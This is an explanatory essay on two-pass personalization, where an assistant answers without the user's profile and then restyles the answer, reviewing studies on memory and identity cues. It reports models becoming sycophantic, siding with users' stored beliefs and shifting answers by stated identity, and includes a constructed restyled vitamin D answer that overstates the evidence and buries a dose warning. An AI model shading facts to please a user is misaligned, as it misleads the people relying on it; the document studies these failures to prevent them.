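# Answering without the user's profile, then restyling the answer for the user

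## What the two-pass design is and the problem it addresses

To personalize its answers, an AI assistant needs a profile of the user, which is a record of the user's stated traits and preferences, opinions, and earlier conversations. The simplest method, one-pass personalization, puts the profile in the prompt with the question, and the model uses both to write a single answer.

The two-pass design splits the work in half:

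1. The user's question goes to a language model without the profile.
2. The model writes an answer meant for anybody who might ask that question. This is the neutral answer.
3. The neutral answer and the profile go together to a restyler, which can be a second model or the same model under a different prompt.
4. The restyler rewrites the neutral answer in a tone and vocabulary that suit the user, with examples the user will recognise. This is the restyling pass, and its product is the restyled answer.

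In some versions, a program or another model then compares the restyled answer with the neutral one, and the user gets the neutral answer if the two disagree.

In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) write one-pass personalization as *y = M(x, P)*, where *x* is the question, *P* the set of things known about the user, *M* the model and *y* the answer. In the same notation, the two-pass design is *n = M(x)* followed by *y = R(n, P)*, where *n* is the neutral answer and *R* the restyler. Because *M* does not receive the profile in the two-pass design, *n* cannot depend on it unless the question itself reveals the same information. *R* does receive the profile, and nothing in the formula stops it from changing the substance of the answer. But *R* only has to rephrase an existing text, whereas in one-pass personalization *M*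 has to work out what is true with the profile in its prompt. The two-pass design also produces a neutral answer to compare with the restyled one, which one-pass personalization does not.

The two-pass design doesn't guarantee that the neutral answer is correct. If the model makes a mistake in *n*, a faithful restyler will keep it in the restyled answer.

Designers separate the two passes because a profile can change answers that ought to be the same for everyone. A preference for short replies can cut off reasoning the model needs, and a stated religion or level of education can change which answer it picks on a factual question. With a user preference in the prompt, every model Okite and colleagues tested got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without one.

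Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, examined whether identity cues affect a model's knowledge or only its answers. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. Each prompt assigned the user one of 18 identities, such as a teenager, a Hindu, an unemployed person or someone with a PhD. Accuracy differed by up to 3.8% between identities. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that tries to tell true answers from false ones using only the model's internal activations. The probe was right 86 to 87% of the time whichever identity the prompt contained. They interpret this to mean that the identity cue changes the model's answer but not its knowledge, so a designer can control the model's input without changing the model.

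That reading is plausible, and it is the best mechanistic argument for the two-pass design. But it rests on one model and one benchmark, and the comparison makes it look somewhat stronger than it is. The probe figure is an average over ten attention heads (components of the network), and averaging smooths out variation that remains in a single accuracy score. Across the three models in the main experiments, factual accuracy varied most with the user's stated education, and the rate of refusing harmful requests varied most with the user's stated career.

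Both groups built a two-pass system in response. In Okite and colleagues' system, Pref-Aligner, one agent answers the question without the user's preferences and a second agent adapts the answer to them. Zhang and colleagues remove identity cues from the question, generate the answer, and treat restyling as an optional last stage with a check and a fallback. They keep an identity cue when the answer depends on it, as when someone's age can change the right dose of a medicine.

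### What should stay constant: one developer's norm

The idea that the facts in an answer should stay the same while its manner varies also appears in the rules that developers write for their own models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public document on how it intends its models to behave, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", which means not flattering users or agreeing with them for the sake of agreeing. In the October 27, 2025 edition, OpenAI asks that the factual part of an answer to an objective question stay the same however the user phrases it. If users add their own opinion, the assistant may acknowledge it, or sympathise with why someone would hold it, but it should not change its position just to agree.

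This rule comes close to specifying the two-pass design. The neutral answer contains the content that must not change, and the restyling pass adds acknowledgement and sympathy. The rule covers opinions that users state when they ask. A profile brings opinions from earlier conversations into the prompt without the user repeating them, and applying the same standard to those opinions is a small extension.

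OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list later updates to the document on December 18, 2025 and August 18, 2026. The August update clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, a related problem.

The passage states one company's norm, which its models don't always follow. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how far models follow their developers' specifications, describes an example. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made the model excessively sycophantic, although the Model Spec already prohibited this. OpenAI traced the problem partly to an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users seem to reward agreement, and training on their ratings pulled the model away from the written rule.

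### Three kinds of drift

Drift is any change of substance between the neutral answer and the restyled answer. Finding it requires breaking the answers into smaller units, usually claims, which are single statements that can be true or false on their own. At the level of claims, drift comes in three kinds.

Fact drift happens when the restyler adds, drops or alters a claim, including its numbers or the conditions under which it holds. Confidence drift happens when the restyler keeps a claim but states it more or less firmly than before. Emphasis drift happens when the restyler keeps every claim but changes their order, length, prominence or framing, so that the reader takes away something different.

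Fact drift, confidence drift and emphasis drift are easiest to tell apart in single edits. Suppose the neutral answer contains the sentence "In people with a deficiency, vitamin D may reduce bone loss." Dropping "in people with a deficiency" is fact drift, because the claim now covers everyone and can be false where the original was true. Dropping "may" is confidence drift, because the claim covers the same people and only its firmness has changed. Moving an unchanged warning from the start of the answer to its last line is emphasis drift, because every claim is intact.

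Real edits are not always this easy to classify. The word "may" sometimes expresses doubt and sometimes means "in some people", as on a medicine label that warns the drug may cause drowsiness. Deleting "may" from the label removes a condition, so that edit is fact drift. Emphasis drift can also gradually become fact drift. A warning that very high doses can cause harm could be cut to a short parenthesis without changing the claim, but cutting it to "go easy on the dose" removes the claim that harm is possible.

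A workable order is to check first whether each claim in the neutral answer has a counterpart in the restyled answer that would be true in the same circumstances, then whether the counterpart is stated with the same confidence, and finally whether it has kept its position and emphasis. Comparing how confidently two sentences are stated makes little sense if they assert different things.

### The vitamin D example

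Suppose a user asks whether vitamin D supplements prevent respiratory infections, and their profile says that they are an amateur runner, sell supplements and like casual prose. A restyler can safely use the running and the preference for casual prose. Using the supplement business is more problematic, because it gives the user a commercial interest in hearing yes.

A good recent source on the question is *Vitamin D supplementation to prevent acute respiratory infections* (Jolliffe, Camargo and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis in *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology* that pooled 40 placebo-controlled trials with 61,589 participants. The outcome was whether a person had at least one acute respiratory infection during the trial. The pooled odds ratio was 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.00, p = 0.057). The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it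 does not, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups.

A neutral answer could consist of four claims:

1. In trials, people who took vitamin D had about 6% lower odds of getting at least one respiratory infection than people who took a placebo.
2. The confidence interval for that result reaches no effect, so the trials do not establish that vitamin D prevents infections.
3. Very high doses of vitamin D can cause harm.
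4. People with a vitamin D deficiency have other reasons to take it, bone health among them.

Claims 1 and 2 come from the meta-analysis, and claims 3 and 4 are general medical knowledge. The trials found no significant rise in kidney stones or in high blood calcium, the usual worry with too much vitamin D, which is a reason to limit claim 3 to very high doses.

The restyled version below is a constructed text and not the output of a real assistant. It contains one planted change of each kind.

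> Good thing to ask before winter training! In the trials, people who took vitamin D got 6% fewer colds, so the effect is small but real. And if you or one of your customers is low on vitamin D, there are other reasons to take it, like keeping your bones healthy. (Very high doses can do harm.)

Most of these changes are legitimate restyling. The greeting and the mentions of winter training and customers don't alter any factual claim about vitamin D, and claim 4 keeps its condition.

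The fact drift is the phrase "6% fewer colds", which keeps the number but changes its meaning. The trials counted people with at least one infection, not how many infections each person had, and the infections included pneumonia as well as colds. The 6% is also a reduction in odds, not risk. In the placebo groups, 49.6% of people had an infection, so the odds were 0.496 / 0.504, or about 0.98. Multiplying by 0.94 gives odds of about 0.92, which corresponds to a risk of 48.0%. At this baseline, 6% lower odds therefore mean only about 3% lower risk. The raw totals are even closer, 48.9% against 49.6%, because they do not weight the trials as the pooled estimate does. If infections had been rare, the reductions in odds and risk would have been nearly equal, and the mistake would have mattered less.

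A restyler with this profile might also cause fact drift by adding a claim, such as "especially if you take it every day," which would please someone who sells daily tablets. Jolliffe and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.84 in trials that gave vitamin D daily and 0.70 in trials with doses of 400 to 1,000 international units a day, both statistically significant. But a further analysis gave no evidence that dosing or age changed the effect, and for adults aged 16 to 64, presumably the runner's group, the odds ratio was 0.95 with an interval from 0.86 to 1.05. Adding the daily-dosing figure without these other results would mislead, even though the figure is accurate.

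The phrase "small but real" is the confidence drift, because the evidence leaves open whether there is an effect. The interval in claim 2 ends at no effect, and Jolliffe and colleagues conclude that there is no statistically significant protection. The result is close to statistical significance, since a fixed-effect model, which assumes that every trial measures the same underlying effect, gave a p-value of 0.047. But the pattern of results across trials suggests that small trials with unfavourable results may be missing from the literature, in which case the estimate of 0.94 is too optimistic. The text also drops the interval, which a strict count of claims would record as a loss, but the main problem is that it states the effect too confidently.

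Confidence can also drift the other way, and human editors cause this even without a user profile. MIMS's *Vitamin D supplementation offers no protection against acute respiratory infections* (2025), a medical news item on the same meta-analysis, has an overstated title. An interval from 0.88 to 1.00 leaves room for a modest benefit, which the title rules out. The item's first sentence is more careful, where the supplements "do not appear to help".

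The emphasis drifts in the dose warning. The warning is a separate claim in the neutral answer, placed third and ahead of the further reasons to take the supplement, but in the restyled answer it comes last, in brackets, after two sentences that favour taking vitamin D. The restyling adds nothing false and leaves the warning equally firm, so a claim-by-claim comparison would not reveal the drift. A runner who skims the answer before reordering stock could still easily miss the warning.

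## The first pass: answering without the user's profile

The first pass is only as neutral as its input. In the vitamin D example, the user's supplement business could reach the model in several ways. The developer may put the profile in the system prompt, the standing text that a chat product places before the user's message. A memory system may carry it over from an earlier conversation, or the user may mention it while asking. Even if the business never comes up, the user may phrase the question in a way that reveals the answer they hope for.

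### What has to stay out

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write the usual arrangement as *p = [M ∥ q]*, where the prompt *p* is the stored memories *M*, as plain text, followed by the question *q*. They tested 18 models this way, using separate test cases for two kinds of failure. The median failure rate was 53% for letting a memory from one part of the user's life intrude on an unrelated question, and 97% for siding with the user's stored beliefs. The team searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these rates don't estimate how often the failures happen in ordinary use, but they do show that nearly every model can fail in these ways.

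Rearranging the memories helps only a little. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted them by domain inside the same prompt in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, and their strongest version cut the intrusions by 8.8% on average.

Filtering out only the inaccurate memories may not be enough. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested memories that were all accurate and relevant to the task, and answer accuracy still fell from 96.0% to 77.3%. Of the answers that had been right without memory, 19.4% became wrong, and all of them changed in the direction of the memory. The size of the drop is uncertain because the percentages fit a test of only about 75 questions, drawn from benchmarks that target this kind of failure.

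A very short text about the user can also be enough to change an answer. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) took questions that GPT-5.2 answered correctly with no context and measured how often it switched to a mistaken view that the user had expressed in an earlier conversation. On moral questions, it switched 5.7% of the time with the whole conversation in the prompt and 41.2% of the time with notes that Mem0, a commercial memory system, had extracted from that conversation. The notes averaged 47 tokens, or roughly 35 words. Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the extraction step, which keeps the user's misconception and discards the assistant's corrections. On science and medical questions, the rates were 1.1% with the whole conversation and 3.5% with the notes.

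A first pass without the profile has to leave out more than saved memories. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* also lists past chats, custom instructions, files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT may use remembered details to word its web searches, so a first pass that never receives the profile can still work from search results that the profile influenced. Users can get something close to a profile-free answer by starting a temporary chat and choosing "Unpersonalized", which leaves out memories and custom instructions.

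Opinions inside the question are harder to withhold than separate remarks, because they are often part of what the user is asking. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) put the same factual question to models with and without a remembered remark that pointed to a wrong answer, and the sycophancy rate of DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 24.3% to 52.3% with the remark. A program can delete a remark like that, but it can't so easily remove the slant from "Will this drug work for my condition?", which proposes its own answer. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of health conversations with chatbots, found leading questions of this kind in about 23% of messages that asked about treatments. Rewriting the question as "What is the best drug for this condition?" would remove the slant, but the user asked about a particular drug and would reasonably expect an answer about it.

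### Why the neutral answer needs its own call

A developer could save a model call by putting the question and the profile in one prompt and telling the model to draft a neutral answer before adapting it. The draft would look like a first pass, but the profile could still influence it, because a language model computes each word from all the text that precedes it in the context. Telling the model to disregard the profile doesn't remove the profile from the context.

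*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) measures how much stating a person's race and gender changes a model's decisions about them. Christian and Mazor adapted 65 scenarios from an existing dataset, each ending in a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and wrote versions with and without the person's race and gender. They then compared the model's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of answering "yes" in the two versions. The figures below are the average gaps, so a model that disregarded race and gender would score close to zero.

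| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| The same, with an instruction to ignore them | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| The same, with an instruction to answer as if it did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The same, followed by a correctly redacted copy to answer from | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A gap of 3.85 multiplies or divides the odds of a "yes" by about 47, although an answer that was already near certain might not flip. Every instruction moved the model's answers further from the blind ones than giving no instruction did. This includes the last row, which is the closest to "draft neutrally, then adapt" because the model had a clean version of the scenario and was told to use nothing else.

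The instructions mostly reduced the average preference for particular groups, and the redacted copy made that preference statistically undetectable. But a neutral answer has to match what the model would have written without the information, case by case, and the instructions failed on that measure. A fresh call worked, in which Christian and Mazor gave the model the verdict of a copy of itself that had received only the redacted scenario. The gap then fell below the no-instruction level for both models, and no significant preference for any group remained.

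Both models answered in a single word and neither is recent, so the size of the effect on a drafted paragraph from a current model is unknown. Older work on user opinions found an effect in the same direction. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, had Llama 2 70B rewrite trivia questions without the user's opinion and answer from the rewrite alone. This raised accuracy from 62.8% to 80.3%, compared with 82.0% on questions that had never contained an opinion. Accuracy was 74.5% when the original question stayed in the context beside the rewrite, and 71.7% when the model was only instructed to answer without bias.

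### Cleaning the question

Making a separate call keeps the stored profile out of the first pass, but the call still includes whatever users write about themselves in the question. The first two stages of Identity-Robust Generation, Zhang and colleagues' system, deal with that information.

1. GLiNER2, a small model that labels phrases by category, finds the words that state the user's age, race, education, career and so on.
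2. A language model judges, for each phrase, whether removing it would change the facts, rules or constraints needed for a correct answer.
3. The same prompt has the model copy out the question, keep the critical phrases word for word, and delete the smallest clause that holds each of the others. It may not paraphrase, and if it is unsure about a phrase it must keep it.
4. A model answers the cleaned question. This is the neutral answer.

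In one of their examples, a user mentions being in high school and then asks what the sign of the covenant is for Jewish males. The remark about school is removed, but "Jewish" is kept because the question is about a Jewish practice.

Other researchers also treat choosing what to use as a separate step. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) divides personalization into extracting the user's attributes, matching them to the prompt and writing the response. It counts an attribute as a match if it should influence the response in any way, so a preference for bullet points can qualify. Zhang and colleagues ask more narrowly whether the answer would need different information. This is the right test for a first pass, because the restyler can apply a preference for bullet points later.

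To test the two stages, they attached each of the 18 identities to questions from four benchmarks and ran them through Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B. They scored the variation between identities with a measure called personalization bias:

PB = (1/|I|) Σ |s_i − s̄|

Here *I* is the set of identities, *s_i* is the model's score when the user has identity *i*, and *s̄* is the mean score over all identities. If three identities scored 80%, 81% and 82%, the mean would be 81%, the distances from it would be 1, 0 and 1 percentage points, and PB would be 0.67 percentage points. The table gives the change in PB, averaged over the three models, relative to answering the question with the identity included.

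| Benchmark | What it scores | Instruction not to use the identity | Cleaned question |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Choosing the truth over a popular misconception | −11% | −77% |
| MMLU-Pro | Hard general-knowledge questions with ten options | −73% | −89% |
| AmbigQA | Finding every reading of an ambiguous question and answering each | −10% | −73% |
| StrongReject | Refusing harmful requests | +32% | −57% |

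Unlike the instruction, cleaning the question reduced PB for every model on every benchmark. The paper's abstract gives an average reduction of 77%, but the four figures in the table average 74%. The 89% reduction on MMLU-Pro comes largely from gpt-oss-20B, whose PB fell from 4.483 to 0.252. For the other two models together, cleaning the question reduced PB by 59% and the instruction reduced it by only 2%, compared with 73% for all three models.

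The starting problem was small in absolute terms. Llama 3.3's PB on TruthfulQA fell from 0.894 to 0.148, or from about seven of the benchmark's 790 questions to about one. But PB can understate the problem because it compares total scores. If one identity makes a model lose ten right answers and gain ten others, its total score doesn't change.

PB also doesn't measure how accurate a model is overall, since a model that answered everybody equally badly would have a PB of zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared Llama 3.3's accuracy on the cleaned questions with its accuracy on questions that had never contained an identity. It scored 0.805 and 0.803 respectively on TruthfulQA, and 0.508 and 0.510 on MMLU-Pro. The differences on the other two benchmarks were equally small, so cleaning the questions did not measurably reduce accuracy.

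Two of the authors also checked 500 rewritten questions by hand and found 98.8% of them correct. In some of the six failures, the model deleted a term the question needed, such as "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. In others it kept an irrelevant one, such as "I am a full-time worker" before a question about whether Americans work longer hours than they used to, presumably because both concern work. The 98.8% probably overstates the model's accuracy. The researchers made the test items by joining identity phrases to general-knowledge questions, so there can't have been many of the hard cases, in which the identity really changes the answer.

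The method still worked when the wording of the identity changed. With "I was born in 1985" in front of the questions, Llama 3.3's accuracy on TruthfulQA differed by 2.07 points from its accuracy with no identity stated, and cleaning cut the difference to 0.08. A plain instruction did slightly better on that phrase, at 0.05, but worse on the other two phrases taken from real conversations.

The cues that the system doesn't try to catch matter more for personalization. GLiNER2 looks for demographic categories, so the system might remove "I sell supplements" as a statement about career but would keep "I'm convinced vitamin D works", because opinions aren't among those categories. Zhang and colleagues also don't try to catch implicit cues such as writing style and earlier conversation. An assistant with a real profile would need to apply the same relevance test to opinions, and the tests with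 memories suggest that opinions change answers much more than demographic labels do.

### What the separation guarantees

Write *Q* for the text that reaches the first pass, *A* for the neutral answer and *Y* for the restyled answer. With *P* for the profile as before, the two passes are

A = f(Q)
Y = g(A, P)

where *f* is the answering model and *g* the restyler. If *Q* stays the same and *P* changes to any other profile, the distribution of *A* stays the same. (A model that samples its words can give different answers to one question, so the guarantee covers the distribution and not each single answer.) This holds by construction for any model, however sycophantic, and no experiment is needed to establish it. A prompt that asks for neutrality can't offer anything comparable.

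The guarantee doesn't cover what the question itself reveals about the user, and even spelling can suggest the user's age. If another model cleans the question first, its mistakes also end up in *Q*.

It also stops at *A*, because the restyler receives the profile and could discard *A* without breaking either equation. Christian and Mazor saw a version of this in a test on 60 disputes between the user and someone else, such as roommates arguing over the dishes. They gave GPT-4.1 the verdict of a copy that did not know which party was the user. It kept that verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it went against them, so having a neutral answer in the prompt did not stop the model from leaning towards the user. GPT-4.1 was deciding the disputes, not restyling an answer, and a restyler might well defer more often.

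### Questions that depend on the user

Some questions have no good neutral answer. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announces a new memory system, shows replies to the same request with and without memory. In one example, the user asks what to buy to use automatic flash metering with their underwater photography setup. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist of flashes, triggers and cables, and the user has to work out which ones fit together. With memory, it takes into account the user's camera, housing and two flashes, names one trigger to buy, and warns that probably no single trigger will work with both flashes.

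Restyling can't turn the first reply into the second. The restyler has the checklist and the profile, so it could say "for your Sony" in a friendly tone. But to name the right trigger, it would have to add product facts that the neutral answer lacks, which is fact drift by definition. If it changes only the style, the user gets a generic answer in a personal voice. OpenAI picked these examples to promote the feature, but the replies differ in content and hardly at all in style.

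The remedy is to let part of the profile into the first pass. If *R* is the part that changes what a correct answer needs, then A = f(Q, R), and the guarantee covers only the rest of the profile. The method therefore depends on choosing *R* well. In an example from Ning and colleagues, knowing that the user is a cardiologist should affect how technical an explanation is, but not which treatment the assistant recommends when the evidence about the patient favours another. A two-pass system would give the user's profession to the restyler and the patient's test results to the first pass. Ning and colleagues' own system instead keeps every memory in the prompt, with a written instruction for each about what it may and may not influence. This is more flexible but gives up the guarantee.

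Zhang and colleagues' rule of keeping a phrase when in doubt seems right for phrases mentioning a deficiency or a pregnancy, where leaving them out could make the answer dangerous. It is the wrong default for a phrase mentioning a supplement business, where leaving it out would at most make the answer blander.

### Later turns in a conversation

Chat assistants normally send the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. In a two-pass system the user has seen the restyled answers, so the obvious history to send is the questions and the restyled answers. The second neutral answer is then

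A₂ = f(Q₁, Y₁, Q₂), where Y₁ = g(A₁, P)

and *A₂* depends on the profile through *Y₁*, even though nobody put the profile in the first pass. If the first restyled answer told the runner that the effect of vitamin D was "small but real", the model starts its second answer with that sentence in its own earlier words.

Models build on their own earlier replies. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asked for code using one clustering method and later asked for a different one. The model carried a setting from the old code into the new code, which introduced a bug. With its earlier reply removed from the context, it wrote correct code. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) makes the general claim that when users reveal a task bit by bit, a model is on average less likely to answer correctly given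 the user's messages and its own replies than given the user's messages alone.

It is less clear how much of a user's slant carries over this way. Bensal and colleagues found that the model switched to the wrong answer 2.8% of the time when the assistant had supported a user's scientific misconception earlier in the conversation, and 1.0% of the time when the assistant had pushed back. Both rates are low, and a restyler that only softens the wording should have less effect than an assistant that agrees outright.

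The fix is to keep two records, one of what the user saw and one for the first pass, which holds the cleaned questions and the neutral drafts:

A₂ = f(Q₁, A₁, Q₂)

No restyled text enters the history, so the guarantee carries over from turn to turn. None of these studies tested a history of neutral drafts, but Huang and colleagues' results suggest that models would cope with one. They replaced every earlier assistant reply in real conversations with a one-sentence summary, and an LLM judge often rated the answers as good as or better than those written with the full history. Removing the whole history made the answers much worse. A neutral draft preserves far more of a reply than a one-sentence summary does.

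The user's follow-ups remain a problem, because people respond to the text they saw. If the runner writes "since the effect is real, what dose should I suggest to customers?", the second question is now based on the confidence drift in the first restyled answer, and a filter for identity terms won't catch it. Follow-ups can also refer to things the neutral draft doesn't contain, such as "the winter training point". Another model could rewrite each follow-up as a question that stands alone, but it would need the restyled conversation to know what the user meant, and its rewrite could bring back some of the slant. Many turns wouldn't need a rewrite. Huang and colleagues classified 36.4% of user turns as answerable from the current message alone, and the first pass can answer those without any history.

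## The second pass: ways of building the restyler

The restyler is the only part of a two-pass system that handles both the user's profile and the substance of the answer, so most drift starts there. Developers can limit this drift by restricting how much of the neutral answer the restyler may change, from the whole text down to single words, and what else it receives as input.

Most published restylers come from research on imitation, where a system learns to write as a particular user would and researchers score its output against text the user wrote. An assistant's restyler instead writes to the user. A good imitation score means that the output resembles the user's own text, which is weak evidence that the output kept the first draft's facts.

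### Rewriting the whole answer from a prompt

A general-purpose model can restyle an answer without additional training if it is prompted to change only the presentation. It writes the whole answer again. The second agent in Pref-Aligner, the system by Okite and colleagues, works this way.

A prompted restyler has the most freedom. It generates every word anew, including numbers and conditions, and the only safeguard against changing the substance is an instruction in the prompt.

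The developer has firmer control over what goes into that prompt. Suppose the profile divides into *S*, the details that help with style, and *B*, everything else. A restyler that receives only *S* computes

Y = g(A, S)

and the distribution of *Y* stays the same whatever *B* contains. This is the guarantee of the first pass, applied a second time. In the vitamin D example, *S* holds the running and the taste for casual prose, and *B* holds the supplement business. A restyler without *B* can't shade the answer to please a seller. Telling it to ignore the business would protect much less, since Christian and Mazor found that instructions of that kind moved models further from their blind answers. The price is small, as the user only loses a remark about customers.

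It is less clear whether the restyler should also receive the question. The question helps it judge which details matter, but a restyler that has the question, the profile and a draft can answer again instead of restyling, which amounts to one-pass personalization with a draft as extra input.

### Editing only where needed

Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained a small model to correct the answers of larger ones, reasoning that correcting an answer is easier than writing a good one from scratch. Two-pass personalization also revises an existing answer, but a restyler uses the user's profile and is supposed to preserve the substance of a good answer. Aligner has no user profile and is supposed to change the substance of bad answers, so its success is not evidence that restylers keep facts intact.

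The same idea suggests a restyler that returns a list of replacements for a program to apply. The rest of the text would then match the neutral answer word for word, so a checker would only have to look at the replaced passages. But even a one-word edit can change the meaning, as deleting "may" from the vitamin D sentence would by removing the doubt.

### A rewriter trained for the job

Hao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reflective Personalization Optimization*, trained a separate restyler, which they call a reflection model. (PERPL, a rewriter trained on simulated readers, is another attempt.) Their system, RPO, answers a question in three steps:

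1. A model that the developer can't modify, GPT-4.1 mini in most of the experiments, answers the question without any information about the user. This draft is a true neutral answer.
2. A search model takes the question and the neutral answer together and finds the most relevant of the user's past texts.
3. The restyler, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, receives the question, the neutral answer and those texts. It writes out some reasoning about the user's habits, then the final answer.

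The training data are questions for which the user's real answer is known. A teacher model compares the neutral answer with one of the user's earlier texts and writes the reasoning that leads from the neutral version to the personal one. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples first trains the restyler to give the user's real answer a high probability.

Reinforcement learning follows. The restyler writes 16 candidate answers per question and receives a reward of the form

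reward = task score − β · KL

The task score measures agreement with the user's real answer. The KL term penalises the restyler for moving far from its fine-tuned version, and β sets the strength of the penalty. During this stage the number of past texts in the prompt grows from two to six, so that the restyler learns to cope with less relevant ones. No term rewards the restyler for keeping the content of the neutral answer.

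Hao and colleagues tested RPO on four tasks from LaMP, a personalization benchmark: choosing a tag for a film, predicting a product review's star rating, writing a title for a scientific abstract and rephrasing a tweet. The table compares versions of the restyler. Overlap is ROUGE-1, which scores the words an output shares with the user's own text, and rating error is the average difference in stars between the predicted and actual ratings.

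| System | Tag accuracy | Rating error | Title overlap | Tweet overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, past texts in the prompt | 0.213 | 0.332 | 0.382 | 0.487 |
| Two passes, untrained restyler with a prompt | 0.256 | 0.329 | 0.393 | 0.490 |
| Two passes, reinforcement learning only | 0.342 | 0.324 | 0.415 | 0.496 |
| Two passes, fine-tuning only | 0.376 | 0.319 | 0.438 | 0.503 |
| Two passes, both stages | 0.403 | 0.310 | 0.488 | 0.526 |

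The prompted restyler did little better than one pass except on film tags, and most of the gain came from training. Comparisons are safest within a single experiment, because RPO's tag accuracy is 0.403 in this table, 0.355 in a test on new users and 0.565 in a comparison of search models. Differences in the test data don't obviously explain all of that variation.

The tasks are a bigger problem than the scores. In one published example, GPT-4.1 mini tags a film about a princess's night out in Rome as "romance", and the restyler changes the tag to "comedy" because this user tends to label films about deceptions and mix-ups that way. In another, the restyler raises a predicted rating from 2 to 3 because the user is lenient with products that still half work. Both changes are sensible on LaMP, where the right answer is whatever the user would have said, but they would be fact drift in an assistant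 that answers factual questions. A restyler trained this way on the supplement seller's old messages would learn to repeat the seller's claims about vitamin D.

The tweets are closer to the restyling an assistant needs. "I have a lot to do today" became "Got a ton to do today", which kept the meaning. But Hao and colleagues measured only how closely the outputs matched the users' own tweets, so their results don't show how often restyling keeps the meaning.

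Another test suggests the same thing. They kept the trained restyler and replaced the first model with DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-30B or GPT-4o mini, and film-tag accuracy was 0.465, 0.469 and 0.467 respectively. They conclude that the restyler works with any first model, which would be useful if true. But the figures would look the same if the restyler paid little attention to the neutral answer. The comparison leaves out the scores of the three first drafts, which would help to separate these explanations.

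### Drafting and adapting in turns on the user's device

If the restyler runs on the company's servers, the user's profile has to be there too. Running it on the user's phone or laptop avoids this, but only a small model fits there, and small models write worse. Two systems from 2026 divide the work between a large model on the server and a small one on the device, and the models take turns within a single answer.

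Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, describe a system called P³ that works in rounds:

1. The device searches the profile for ten items that bear on the question. This happens once, at the start.
2. The server model, which has only the question, drafts ten tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. The device model has the question and the profile items. For each drafted token, it divides the probability it gives that token by the probability of its own favourite for the same position. If the ratio is at least 0.05, the token stays.
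4. At the first token that fails, the device model substitutes its favourite and discards the rest of the draft.
5. The server receives the text so far, with email addresses, phone numbers and similar details from the profile masked, and drafts the next ten tokens.

The rounds continue until the answer is complete. In an invented example, the server drafts "the effect may be small", and the device model, with the seller's profile in its prompt, gives "may" a probability of 2% and "is" 60%. The ratio of the first to the second is 0.033, so the device model replaces "may" with "is", and the server continues from "the effect is". The rule treats hedges and digits like any other word.

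Only the first ten tokens are a neutral draft in the strict sense. After that the server continues a text that the profile may already have changed, which is the leak from later turns of a conversation, moved inside one answer. The server never writes a complete neutral answer either. A developer who wanted one for comparison, or for a fallback, would have to ask for it separately. (The server's prompt even requests a personalized answer, although it contains nothing about the user.)

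In a sample of 200 answers, the device model wrote 9.2% of the tokens, about 23 out of 253, and accepted the whole draft in 62.8% of rounds. Even small edits can change the advice, though. In Salemi and Zamani's own example, a student asks how to cope with failing academically, and the device model replaces the suggestion of "staying positive" with "staying organized". Salemi and Zamani present this one-word edit as a more concrete version of vague advice, but it is also different advice.

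Salemi and Zamani scored P³ on 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, a benchmark of personal questions, each with a list of the points the asker wanted covered. An LLM judge rated how well the answers covered those points, on a scale from 0 to 1. With Qwen 2.5 models, the server model alone averaged 0.424, the small device model with the profile 0.395, and the two together 0.462. Giving the profile to the server model raised the score to 0.492. The scoring has no penalty for changing what the server would otherwise have said.

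In the privacy test, an attacking model given the question and the answer picked the right user out of five 24% of the time, compared with 22.5% when given only the question and 20% by chance. The server receives an answer shaped by the profile, though not the profile itself.

In P³'s published algorithm, a higher threshold makes the device model replace more tokens, but Salemi and Zamani's discussion of the threshold tests describes the opposite effect. Anyone who builds on P³ should therefore check how the threshold works.

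Lv, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecSteer*, reverse the roles. The small model on the device has the user's history and writes the draft, and the large model on the server checks it without the history. SpecSteer therefore has no neutral first pass at all. The model without the profile acts as a checker, and it accepts a drafted token with probability

α = min(1, P_large / (λ · P_small))

Here *P_large* is the probability the large model gives the token, *P_small* is the probability from a copy of the small model that also lacks the history, and *λ* sets how strict the check is. With *λ* = 0.5, a token with *P_large* = 2% and *P_small* = 10% has a 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.10) = 40% chance of acceptance.

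The division keeps the check from rejecting details that come from the user's history. If the draft mentions the user's favourite restaurant, "Gino's", the large model gives the name a very low probability because it doesn't have that history, and a plain check would reject the name. The small model without the history also gives the name a low probability, so the ratio stays near 1 and the name passes. When the server rejects a token, the replacement comes from the large model's scores plus the difference the history makes to the small model's scores, and the device resumes drafting from there.

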